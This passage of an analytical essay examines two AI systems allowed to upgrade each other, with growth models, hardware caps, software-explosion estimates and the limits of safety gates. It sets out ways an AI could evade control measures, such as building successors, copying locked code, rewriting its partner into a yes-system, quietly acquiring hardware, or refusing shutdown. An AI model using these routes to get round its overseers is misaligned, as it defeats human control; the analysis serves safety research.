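and in the long run both systems grow exponentially at the rate √(ab). If a is 0.2 and b is 0.05, the pair grows at 0.1, just like a pair in which both rates are 0.1.

Because of the square root, slowing only one system slows the pair much less. Suppose both rates are 0.1 and the operators make A a hundred times slower at improving B, for example by having a person approve every change. The pair's growth rate falls only by a factor of ten, to 0.01. The pair now doubles every 69 units of time instead of every 7, which gives the operators much more time, but growth is still exponential. It stops being exponential only if b is exactly zero, in which case A gains a fixed amount per unit of time.

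### Fifty rounds

AI systems usually improve in versions rather than continuously, so we can count their progress in rounds. Suppose every system starts at level 1, and each upgrade adds 10% of the improver's current level to the system that receives it.

| Arrangement | Level after 50 rounds | Level after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One system improves itself | 117 | 13,781 |
| A and B upgrade each other in every round | 117 | 13,781 |
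| A and B take turns | about 12 | about 148 |
| B upgrades A, but B never changes | 6 | 11 |

The lone system's level grows by 10% each round. When both members of the pair upgrade at once, each also grows by 10%, because its partner's level equals its own. If they take turns, each system receives only 25 upgrades in 50 rounds, and the pair needs about 95 rounds to reach 117. If B never changes, A gains only 0.1 per round, however high its level rises.

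The slowdown from taking turns depends on the assumption that each system only adds to what its partner already has. But the paired design lets A change any of B's code, so A could delete B's program and write a new one. If A can write a program 10% better than itself, B reaches level 1.1. B then writes a program at level 1.21 onto A's machine, and so on. After 50 rounds the pair again reaches 117, even though only one system changed in each round. To slow the pair down, a turn-taking rule would also have to limit how much of its partner's code a system may replace.

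### Loops and chains

We can see which arrangements can grow exponentially by drawing an arrow from each system to every system it improves, as Hanson did with tools. If the set of systems is fixed and the arrows form no loop, at least one system receives no improvements. Any system that only this one improves will gain the same amount in every round, as A did with the unchanging partner.

A longer chain grows faster. If A stays fixed and improves B, while B improves a third system, C, then by the same 10% rule C reaches 18 after 50 rounds, which is more than the turn-taking pair reaches. After 100 rounds, however, C is at about 60 and the pair is at 148. The pair's exponential growth eventually overtakes a chain of any fixed length. So an arrangement without loops is safer in the long run, but not necessarily over the period that matters to its operators.

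Exponential growth in a fixed set of systems therefore requires an improvement loop, and banning self-edits removes only the shortest kind. If the designers also stopped any two systems from improving each other, A could still improve B, B improve C, and C improve A. With equal starting levels and simultaneous upgrades, all three would reach 117 after 50 rounds. But a loop doesn't guarantee exponential growth. When β is ½, even a self-improving system grows more slowly than exponentially.

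People are already part of loops like these. Turchin (2018) points out in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* that engineers need a powerful computer to design a new processor, and describes Google as a "self-improving organization" that writes software to help it design the next version of its software. The speed of human thought limits how fast such an organization can improve.

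Such teams of people and AI, like the paired design, fall under what Yampolskiy calls "indirect" recursive improvement. But he hesitates to call today's AI research self-improvement, because the scientists do not get any better. In the model, they resemble the partner that never changes. The difference between 6 and 117 therefore depends on whether whoever makes the improvements also receives them, and has little to do with whether improvement is direct or indirect. As AI systems take over more of the research, the unchanging scientists matter less, and the team behaves more like the pair.

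### What the model leaves out

The numbers above assume that every upgrade works, that useful upgrades never become harder to find, and that checking them takes no time.

Useful changes usually do become harder to find. The University of Cambridge describes agents that edit their own code, test the variants and keep those that score better. Such an agent slows down or stalls once it has learned everything a fixed test can distinguish. A and B would have the same problem if they judged each other by one unchanging test. Computer chess has a different kind of diminishing return. According to Turchin, a program's search depth grows with the base-3 logarithm of the number of positions it examines, so each extra move of depth takes three times as much work.

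Yampolskiy also reports a proof by Mahoney that the nth version of a self-improving program can be only about log n more complex than the first. Anyone who has the first program and knows the number n can recreate the nth version by running the process, so the later version contains almost no new information. After a million rewrites, the difference is about 20 bits. The proof should also apply to A and B as a pair if they receive nothing from outside, because together they form one larger program. But a program can become much more capable without becoming much more complex. The game-playing program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, starting with little more than the rules.

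Turchin accepts that returns diminish, but argues that this may not matter much. He counts about 30 ways for an AI to improve, such as faster processors, more training data and better code, and assumes that each yields just one doubling. Together, 30 doublings would give a gain of slightly more than a billion times, without any recursion. The calculation treats the gains as independent, which is doubtful. For example, a faster processor does not help a program that spends most of its time waiting for data. Still, an AI might become dangerous without an improvement loop. A commenter on a 2015 forum post argued that a fast AI with an IQ of 200 could be very dangerous even if it never improved.

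Some changes also make a system worse. Suppose half of all upgrades raise the level by 20% and half lower it by 10%. After 50 rounds, a system that keeps every upgrade has multiplied its level by about 7, while a system that detects and rejects the harmful upgrades has multiplied its level by about 95. Yampolskiy worries most about errors that do no immediate harm, because they are very hard to detect. They can accumulate over many versions until the system breaks down or starts to misjudge the quality of new versions.

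Detecting small differences takes a lot of testing. Turchin cites a chess programmer's estimate that confirming a 1% improvement takes more than 10,000 games between the old and new versions, or about a day on a home computer. Even that many games may be too few. If there were no draws, a new version no stronger than the old one would still score 5,050 to 4,950 or better about one time in six. Reducing the chance of such a fluke to a few percent would take roughly 30,000 to 40,000 games, and an improvement half as large would take four times as many.

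More complex systems also have more ways to fail, so they take longer to test. Suppose β is 1, but a system at twice the level takes twice as long to check after each 10% upgrade. Its upgrades are then twice as large but come half as often, so its level rises at a constant rate, just as if its partner never changed. Testing alone could therefore turn runaway growth into steady growth. But better systems may be better at testing, and a developer in a hurry can skip some of the tests.

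These obstacles affect a lone self-improver as much as a pair, but the pair avoids some others. Yampolskiy suggests that a system may be too complex to understand itself, as a squirrel cannot understand a squirrel's brain. A system simulating itself would need all of its memory for the simulation, leaving none to record the result. And a system has nothing above its highest-level decision-making parts to judge whether a change to them is good. In the paired design, B can judge A's highest-level parts from outside, and can simulate A if B has the larger memory. Two equal machines would still have trouble simulating each other. On the whole, though, a partner makes improvement easier, so the pair could improve faster than a single system that edits itself.

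### Building a successor

A can also build a new AI, and the argument about loops, which considered only A and B, then no longer applies. Suppose A is at level 1 and builds a successor that is 10% better than itself, the successor builds another that is 10% better again, and so on. The fiftieth successor is at about level 117. No system has changed itself or its builder, so the arrows form a growing chain with no loops.

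The July 2015 forum post argued that AIs can improve themselves without modifying themselves, so locking an AI's code is not an effective safety measure. The easiest way, according to the post, is for the AI to create another agent and transfer its resources and abilities to that agent. A commenter remarked that people are planning to do the same by building AI, since they can't redesign their own brains.

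The note also described an AI that changes its surroundings instead of itself. Suppose it is designed to pay more attention to problems that people bring to it. It could influence which people come to it, and so hear more of what it wants to hear. If it is not allowed to experiment on people, it could give advice that leads to more natural experiments. In the comments, the note's author compared this to getting to work faster. A person can train to run faster, which changes the person, or work from home, which changes only the arrangement. A rule about A's code, weights or hardware would not cover changes to A's surroundings.

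In a separate forum thread, someone asked whether unchangeable code could stop an AI from improving explosively. One commenter replied that an AI whose code was in read-only memory could copy the code into ordinary memory, improve the copy and run it on another computer. If it could not read its own code at all, it could write a new AI from scratch with the same goal, which the commenter thought would be only slightly harder than improving an existing design. On this view, an explosion depends on each AI being able to build a smarter one, whether or not the new code is based on the old.

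Writing an AI from scratch may be much harder than that reply suggests, especially now that most of a model's skill is in weights that take huge amounts of computing to train. But A can skip most of that work, because it must be able to read B's code and weights to improve B, and so always has a working AI to copy. That access also rules out another commenter's proposal on the 2015 note to keep an AI ignorant of its own source code and the principles behind it, so that it could not build a strong successor. If A and B have similar designs, each learns about its own workings by studying the other.

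A can create a successor without a third computer by writing it into B, as in the turn-taking example. The rules treat this as an ordinary change to B. One participant in the discussion of the Lisp post suggested a definition that would cover some successors: an agent has modified itself into another if the new agent runs on the same hardware as the old one. A would then break the ban by handing its own machine to a successor, but not by putting the successor on B's machine or a rented one.

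The AI researcher Steve Omohundro expected capable systems to look for such routes. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that goal-seeking systems will tend to improve themselves unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency, because a more capable system is better at reaching almost any goal. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he considered two ways of stopping them. Operators could put barriers around a system's machine code, but the system would treat these as problems to solve. They could also give it a kind of revulsion to changing itself, but it might then build "proxy agents" to do the computations it could not do itself, or write a changeable layer of software on top of its fixed code. He called trying to block every such route hopeless, and recommended making sure that self-improving systems behave well.

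That conclusion applies to systems that are determined to improve, but building a successor is risky for them too. Turchin calls this the "parent and child" problem. Before the child can resist being switched off, the parent AI has to check that it is more capable, free of serious bugs and loyal to the parent's goals. If the child passes, the parent should switch itself off, but it might refuse. The parent therefore has the same safety problem with its child that people have with the parent. A cautious AI might build only simple tools that it can control, or nothing at all.

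But an AI that edits itself can't easily avoid this problem either. A program that rewrites its instructions while running them is likely to crash. Turchin therefore expects a self-improving AI to edit a copy of its code and then restart, or to run the new version on a second computer. Either way, the old version produces its replacement, so careful self-modification looks a lot like both succession and the paired design, in which one system can keep running while it changes the other. An AI trying to improve itself safely might choose the paired design on its own.

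After enough rewrites, little of a system's original code may be left, which makes it unclear what "self" refers to in "recursive self-improvement". Yampolskiy suggests that RSI could instead stand for "recursive source-code improvement", in which a system tries to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. By that definition, a ban on self-modification does not prohibit recursive improvement.

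### Improvement without self-improving agents

The engineer K. Eric Drexler went further and questioned whether anyone would want an AI that improves itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he treats AI research as a collection of loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, creating benchmarks, searching for better model architectures and designing chips. None of them requires an AI that can do everything. Developers can automate them one at a time with specialized tools, and each tool can help produce better versions of the others. As developers automate more tasks, the feedback between them tightens, and AI could improve at a pace with "no obvious limits".

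In this picture, the whole collection of systems improves recursively, but no single system improves itself. The process might produce an AI that redesigns itself, but it does not need one. Drexler also thinks self-modification would often be a worse method. Developers can collect data from many running copies of a system, use it to build an upgrade centrally, and then test and distribute the upgrade. Each released version can stay fixed while in use. Someone could call this self-modification if the new version replaced the old one automatically, but the term would reveal little about how the improvement happened.

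A ban on self-modification would therefore do little to slow progress. If AI research goes the way Drexler describes, developers would rarely have a tool modify itself, and the ban would still allow every loop in which tools improve each other.

Drexler nevertheless finds this kind of improvement less frightening than Good's ultraintelligent machine, because people can inspect and test the separate tools, keep them on narrow tasks, and decide what the collection should work on. He sees no good reason to put the whole process inside a single opaque agent. The paired design gives up much of this advantage. It keeps the improvement loop but has two general systems do all the research and rewrite each other, and it does not require anyone to look at what passes between them.

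## How much does fixed hardware hold back?

A hardware cap applies regardless of which system edits which. If A and B have a fixed number of processors, they and any successor they build on their own machines must run on those processors. Jeff Davis and Yudkowsky discussed how much protection this gives in August 1999.

Davis reasoned that a first seed AI needs some minimum amount of hardware to run, and that its descendants will never have more than that unless someone adds it. The software might become far more efficient, but Davis did not see how the gain could be unlimited. Developers could therefore keep the process under control by ordinary experiment. They would run different seed programs on machines of different sizes and measure how much each combination improved. They would contain the AI, talk to it, and change its code until they liked its answers. They would give it more hardware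 only after that, while watching for signs of "attitude".

Yudkowsky guessed that a first seed AI would be "so massively inefficient" that its hardware could easily support transhuman intelligence, once a program only slightly below that level was writing the code. He didn't know whether the same hardware could support superintelligence. He also doubted that anyone would run Davis's experiments, because building several of the last seed AIs would be too expensive. He thought interviews would not keep a transhuman AI in check, because it could work out what to say to make people do what it wanted.

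Davis's premise partly supports Yudkowsky's conclusion, because the minimum hardware depends on how inefficient the first version is. Suppose the first version needs 10,000 processors to do what the best possible program could do on ten. Its builders have to supply all 10,000, so later versions start with a thousand times the hardware they need to match it.

### How high is the ceiling?

*Why AI may not foom*, a forum post from the early 2010s, treats an AI's intelligence as the quality of its software multiplied by the amount of its hardware:

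C = S × H.

Here H could be the number of processors, and S the useful work that the software gets out of each one. Under a cap, H stays the same, so it cancels when we compare the best possible version with the first:

C(best) ÷ C(first) = S(best) ÷ S(first).

Suppose the first version of the pair can do as much research as 100 engineers. If the best possible software is 10 times as good as the first version, the pair can never do more research than 1,000 engineers, and companies already manage research departments of that size. If the best possible software is a million times as good, the limit is the work of 100 million engineers. As Davis says, the gain is bounded in both cases, but the bound offers real protection only in the first.

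Operators can't solve this by choosing a smaller machine. To bring the higher ceiling down to 1,000 engineers, they would have to cut the hardware by a factor of 100,000, and the first version would not run on what was left.

Nobody knows the real ratio, and past software gains vary widely. *Why AI may not foom* cites an analysis which found that about thirty years of compiler research made typical programs only 3.3 to 8.1 times faster. For language models, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that better algorithms made training about 3,360 times more efficient over roughly a decade, and an earlier study put the gain at 22,000 times. Most of the gain came from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from better balancing model size and training data. We can't infer from past gains how many are left, especially when so few changes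 account for them.

The formula also assumes that quantity can replace quality. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that under models of this kind, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. A pair that does the work of 1,000 engineers may therefore be less dangerous than one would expect from that number if the work is only as good as a mediocre engineer's, or more dangerous if the software gains produce ideas that no engineer would have.

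Turchin estimates that an AI starting at the human level could make a total gain of a billionfold, from about 30 separate doublings that multiply together. He sorts the improvements into levels, from hardware at the bottom through learning and code to goals at the top, each with several sublevels. Only four sublevels are hardware: faster processors, more processors, specialized chips and new kinds of components. A cap that ruled out all four would divide the total by 16, which would still leave a gain of about 67 millionfold.

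But the result depends heavily on giving every sublevel the same weight. Turchin also guesses the gain from each sublevel separately. For an AI that has escaped onto the internet, he allows a factor of 3 from faster processors, 100 from specialized chips, and 1,000 to several million from obtaining more hardware. On those figures, a cap on hardware would remove a factor of at least 300,000. Multiplying all his guesses together gives about 10³³, which he says nobody should take as a meaningful prediction. His evidence that gains multiply comes from computer chess, where the gain from more processor cores multiplied the gain from faster ones. Since both are hardware changes, this doesn't show that gains from better code and better learning would multiply as well.

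### A software intelligence explosion

Researchers now discuss the 1999 question as a "software intelligence explosion", meaning AI progress that keeps accelerating through better software alone, on a constant amount of hardware. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, is the most detailed early treatment. It starts at the point where AI systems can do every task in AI research. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so developers who used their training machines to run copies could run hundreds of thousands, and within a few years many millions. If operators set the hardware cap at the size of the cluster that trained A and B, the pair would start with a very large workforce of copies.

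Forethought illustrates the process with a toy model. At first, the hardware can run one AI, which writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AIs. Suppose each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The doublings then take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, so progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month. The intervals keep shrinking, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. The dividing line between slowing down and speeding up is when each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last.

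The returns parameter, r, expresses this as one number. It is the number of times that software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. (It is a different quantity from the ratio of successive gains that the first section also called r.) For software to double once, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Since twice as many AIs are now doing the research, each doubling takes

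2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. Below 1, each takes longer than the last, and above 1, each takes less time. The threshold matches β = 1 in the growth model of the pair.

The ceiling and the returns parameter matter together. The table below shows how long software would take to reach each of the two ceilings if the first doubling took 30 days, which Forethought considers plausible once AI does all the research.

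| Returns parameter | Time to a 10-fold ceiling | Time to a 1,000,000-fold ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 months | 88 years |
| 1 | 100 days | 20 months |
| 3 | 64 days | 81 days |

How long the pair takes to reach a high ceiling depends almost entirely on r. If the ceiling is low, r matters little because the pair reaches it within months anyway. The table holds r constant, but r has to fall towards zero as software approaches its limit, so the last few doublings would take longer than the table shows.

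### What is the returns parameter?

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought collects central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimization problem), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for learning games and other tasks from limited data, and 3.5 for solving logic puzzles. Each estimate is also highly uncertain. For image recognition, r could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4.

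These figures mostly measure how much computing power a task needs. They leave out new abilities, as well as techniques that developers add after training, such as better prompting. Forethought adjusts for both and estimates a range of 1 to 4. It lowers this to about 0.5 to 2 for constant hardware, because all the data come from years when hardware was growing.

Tadepalli's newer estimate separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it gets from each unit of computing power on those tasks. In the model, an explosion on fixed hardware requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. Improving capability alone spreads the same processors over more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows.

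Efficiency has been growing at a continuous rate of about 0.92 a year (about 2.5-fold), and the number of staff at leading AI companies at about 0.86 (about 2.4-fold). Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, r is 3.45, which is further above the threshold but also uncertain. When Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the published evidence, an explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. It mainly reflects how close the estimate is to the threshold. Lowering the efficiency figure by about 6% would prevent an explosion in the model.

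Efficiency is the more relevant half for the paired design. Two systems that can rewrite each other without human help do not have to wait for people to finish tasks, and if their hardware is capped, only greater efficiency can enlarge their workforce. But in Tadepalli's model, people always do some of the research tasks, so its 49% figure does not apply to a pair that does everything itself.

Most of the disagreement about r comes from the rate of software progress. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach finds that algorithms improve training by only about 1.6 times a year if the data and model size stay the same. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the gain in running models at about three times a year, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. The research group Epoch AI compared leading models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* and found that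 reaching the same capability takes about six times less training compute each year. The highest figure, about 60 times a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a study by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Among official and policy documents, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two to six times a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3 to 60.

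Dividing each of these by Tadepalli's figure for the growth of research staff shows how much depends on the choice:

| Estimate | What becomes more efficient | Gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | training, with data and model size fixed | 1.6× | 0.5 |
| Tadepalli | mainly running models, several estimates pooled | 2.5× | 1.1 |
| *The Price of Progress* | running models | 3× | 1.3 |
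| Epoch AI | training leading models | 6× | 2.1 |
| MIRI | training models that catch up with earlier ones | 60× | 4.8 |

The top figure probably overstates what A and B could do. It applies to later models that match a level another model has already reached, and a pair working at the frontier would have no model to catch up with. The other figures may also be too high. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of what people call algorithmic progress may be better training data. A and B could write some data themselves, but without an outside source they might miss much of this gain.

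Better measurements may not be available soon. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* obtained values above and below 1 for three areas of AI, and its main criticism is that researchers have only poor measures of research effort and the resulting progress. Even the cautious figures mean that a hardware cap becomes less effective over time. If efficiency triples each year, a machine of fixed size can do after five years what would have taken 243 such machines at the start.

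### Experiments need processors too

A and B need to run experiments to find better software, because many ideas for training a model look good but fail when tried. Those experiments take computing power, and they would have to share the capped hardware with the two systems that design them. The cap therefore slows both the software and the search for better software, and sceptics expect this to stop a software intelligence explosion before it gets far.

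The dispute is over whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model research output F as a mixture of computing power for experiments, K, and cognitive labour, L. With equal weights, their formula is

F = (½Kᵖ + ½Lᵖ)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Start with K and L both at 1, and suppose that better software lets A and B do 10,000 times as much thinking on the same hardware. If σ is 2, research output rises about 2,550 times. If σ is ½, output almost doubles, and further thinking can never take it past 2. Whitfill and Wu find that when σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. They think this is implausible, because it would mean that a fixed team of human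 researchers could also cause an explosion.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. On a simple reading, this gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean that thinking can replace experiments quite well. But the models were also getting larger, and a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the latest model. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. When they counted experiments of that size instead of raw computing power, σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

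Whitfill and Wu's data can't show which of the two estimates is right. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of the computing power used for training, the ratio a news outlet reported for OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption could badly distort the second estimate in particular, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

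One of Forethought's replies to the sceptics is that better software also lets experiments run on less compute. If anyone could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. This works as long as the experiments stay the same size, but A and B would presumably use their gains to build stronger models and then run experiments near the new frontier. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms make the training run and the experiment more efficient in the same proportion, so a machine can run the same number of near-frontier experiments as before.

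Another reply is that small experiments can predict large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. That could allow a thousand times as many experiments, but in Whitfill and Wu's model a fixed multiple doesn't change whether an explosion happens. To change that, A and B would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments. Forethought also expects a large AI workforce to waste less computing power by catching bugs before an experiment starts, choosing ideas more carefully and stopping a run once the answer is clear. This would help, but the gain is limited because waste can't fall below zero.

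The more promising route is research that needs few large experiments. Better prompts, tools and scaffolds take little computing power to test, and Fan and colleagues' model improved its weights without the usual training. Nobody knows how far these methods can go before developers have to train a new model. Training is a further obstacle because it can take months. Forethought expects this to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, since developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If training became 30 times more efficient, for example, they could cut its length to a third and still put ten times as much effective computing power into the new model.

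Some evidence suggests that algorithmic progress depends partly on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that a decade of advances made large training runs thousands of times more efficient but may have made very small ones only about 20 times more efficient, which was less than the gain from better hardware. The computing power behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Forethought concedes that researchers may have been collecting the easy gains at each new scale, and a capped pair would have no new scales to try. A strict cap on a small machine could therefore slow A and B a great deal. The evidence is much less reassuring for a cap at the size of a modern data centre, where the large gains have already appeared. Tadepalli's model doesn't help here because it leaves out experiments.

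### When the partners can upgrade each other

Davis's ceiling exists only because H is fixed. If A may add processors to B's machine and B may do the same for A, the overall gain is

C(latest) ÷ C(first) = [S(latest) ÷ S(first)] × [H(latest) ÷ H(first)],

and only the software ratio still has a ceiling. Take the safer of the two examples, in which software can never improve more than tenfold. Ten rounds of doubling each other's processors, as in the earlier example, would multiply the hardware by 1,024, so the pair could do about 10,000 times as much as at the start instead of 10.

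Extra processors also remove the shortage of experiments, because A and B can test more ideas and test them at scales that were out of reach before. Even if r for software is below 1, so that progress on a fixed machine would peter out, new hardware can keep it going. Hardware research has also had high returns. Forethought cites estimates that the cost of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of total research spending, and about five times for the graphics chips that AI uses, though it thinks both estimates may be somewhat too high.

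*Why AI may not foom* describes how a self-improving AI could pay for more hardware. In the post's model, an AI with four times the hardware is four times as intelligent. If it can then earn four times as much money, it can buy still more hardware. The post suggests that growth would be fastest if the AI put half its effort into improving its software and half into earning money for processors.

The supply of parts slows this loop. Turchin expects specialized chips to take at least a month to arrive. He notes that an AI would also need money and access to a chip factory, and that a large order might give it away. Even if A is allowed to install a processor in B's machine, it still has to get one. *Why AI may not foom* argues that, with careful planning, people could quite easily keep extra hardware away from an AI that is not yet superintelligent. In that case, the people who control the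 supply would be enforcing a cap on hardware.

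## Does the partner act as a check on dangerous changes?

The hardware cap and the ban on self-editing apply to all changes, whether harmless or dangerous. Only the partner could reject a particular change because of what it would do.

Companies protect their money in a similar way, usually called separation of duties. One employee prepares a payment and another approves it, so a thief needs an accomplice, and a mistake goes through only if both employees miss it. *Commercial Security*, a text on the Cambridge computer laboratory's site, cites security researchers Clark and Wilson's view that separation of duties is an important mechanism in commercial systems.

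Suppose training has given A a harmful goal but left B unaffected. When A asks for an upgrade, B can read A's code and weights, run the proposed version on test problems, and reject it. As long as B remains trustworthy, A does not decide on its own how it is changed.

The permissions alone don't make the partner a check on dangerous changes, because they let each system change the other without anyone's approval. The arrangement is like a payroll office with two clerks who can't set their own salaries but can set each other's. The rules allow A to rewrite B into a system that agrees to every request, and then to request the change A wants made to itself.

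Real separation of duties needs another rule, that no change takes effect until the system receiving it agrees, so every edit would require the consent of both A and B. However, an A with a harmful goal could then refuse B's repairs. The rule also helps only if the partner can recognize a bad change, does not have the same fault as the system proposing it, and has a reason to refuse.

### Can the partner recognize a bad change?

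The objection from the 2013 forum thread, that nobody can reliably check the work of a smarter system, applies to B too, though less than to a human reviewer. If A and B upgrade each other by 10% in every round, B only has to judge a system 10% better than itself, while a person reviewing the fiftieth upgrade would be judging a system at about 117 times the starting level. But by then B has been through dozens of upgrades itself, and a flaw missed early on may have distorted its judgement.

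The objection is also stronger for some properties than for others. A weak chess player can't tell whether a grandmaster's move is good, but can tell whether it is legal and who won the game. Similarly, B can check whether a new version of A runs faster or passes its tests. Checking what A will try to achieve is much harder, because B can't measure anything that would settle what A's goals are.

Even a very reliable reviewer will miss something if it reviews enough changes. If B misses one unsafe change in a thousand, and A proposes 5,000 of them, about five will get through. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a reviewer can avoid this without blocking progress. In the model, a system keeps proposing changes to its own parameters, and a gate accepts or rejects each one. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate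 accepts change number n if it is unsafe, and tₙ the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens requires two things of the gate:

- δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite.
- t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + … is infinite.

The first condition limits the total risk, so the gate has some chance of never accepting an unsafe change. The second rules out a gate that stays safe only by eventually rejecting everything.

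Scrivens proves that a classifier cannot meet both conditions under certain assumptions. A classifier here is a gate that measures some features of a change and accepts it if they resemble those of safe changes. The proof assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, so any set of changes that includes safe ones also includes some unsafe ones. To let through fewer unsafe changes, the classifier has to be stricter, and then it also lets through fewer safe ones. The exact relation is

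tₙ ≤ C·δₙ^β,

where β is between 0 and 1, and C depends on how much the safe and unsafe changes differ. Suppose β is ⅔ and the gate's risk falls as 1/n². Then tₙ is at most C/n^(4/3), and all the t's together add up to no more than about 3.6 × C. However long the system runs, it can expect only a limited number of improvements.

The proof also assumes that parameters vary continuously, that the mix of proposed changes stays the same, and that the risk falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1. If the risk falls more slowly than that, but still fast enough to have a finite total, a classifier may be able to meet both conditions. Scrivens therefore also works out how well the best possible classifier does over a limited number of changes. If safe and unsafe changes have normally distributed scores, with averages Δ standard deviations apart, then

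t = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Suppose the system proposes a million changes, and the gate may run a risk of one in a million on each. The table shows how many it could accept if all of them were safe.

| Separation between safe and unsafe changes (Δ) | Safe changes accepted out of a million |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | about 1.6 |
| 1 | 87 |
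| 4 | about 226,000 |

Scrivens emphasizes the middle row and contrasts it with 500,000 for a gate that could prove half of the safe changes safe. But this comparison depends on the separation. Scrivens measured separations between 0.059 and 0.091 in three physical control systems, which would make a classifier almost useless. Nobody knows the value for changes to an AI's goals. A partner that can read every weight and test a copy might separate good changes from bad ones much better than a simple classifier.

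The figures also limit the risk as if every proposed change could be unsafe. If only one in a thousand is unsafe, the gate can have a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting each unsafe change and still accept only one unsafe change per million proposals on average. With a separation of 1, it could then accept about 18,000 safe changes instead of 87. B's job is therefore manageable if A is well-meaning but fallible. A hostile A would propose unsafe changes more often and reduce the separation by disguising them.

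A gate can avoid the limit by proving that a change is safe instead of estimating whether it is. Scrivens's example starts from a version already shown to be safe. Suppose a robot arm always stays at least 10 centimetres from any obstacle, and changing its parameters by one unit moves its path by at most 50 centimetres. The gate can then accept every version less than 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2 units from the original, because all of them are safe. Its δ is exactly zero, and it can keep accepting the same share of safe changes forever.

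The gate can accept changes forever, but the total improvement is limited because every accepted version lies within 0.2 units of the original. To go further, someone has to establish a new safety margin around a new starting point. Scrivens tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and all 50 versions sampled inside the safe region passed. But "safe" meant only that a standard measure of the model's errors in predicting text had not doubled. For a model with seven billion parameters, the region has room for about two training steps. A proof also needs an exact definition of safety, and nobody has one that covers harmful goals.

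The limit on classifiers should mostly apply to a partner, because the mathematics is the same whether A or B wrote the change. It covers changes to weights better than changes to code, because code does not vary continuously. It is also weaker when the proposals change over time, as they would between two systems that keep improving. Scrivens gives a version for that case under stricter assumptions and lists systems of several agents as an open problem. Avoiding the limit by requiring proofs is harder in the pair. A gate that accepts only proven changes has zero risk as long as nobody alters it, but in the pair the gate is B, which A can rewrite. Each change to B would therefore have to come with a proof that B still checks proofs correctly.

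### Does the partner have the same faults?

If A and B reviewed each change together, the same kind of limit would still apply because, as Scrivens points out, a group of classifiers that must all agree is still one classifier. A second reviewer raises the limit only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the example with a separation of 1, adding an equally good reviewer with unrelated errors could raise the limit from 87 safe changes to about 420, while adding one with exactly the same errors would leave it at 87.

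Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the joint rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose each model accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both models accept 1% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept about 4.2%, and if their errors are identical, both accept 10%.

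One precaution is to build A and B from different families of models. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models, reading each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. Mixing families reduced the correlation between models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, this share rose slightly. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than their variety, so an operator may do better to choose a partner for its accuracy than for its difference from the other model.

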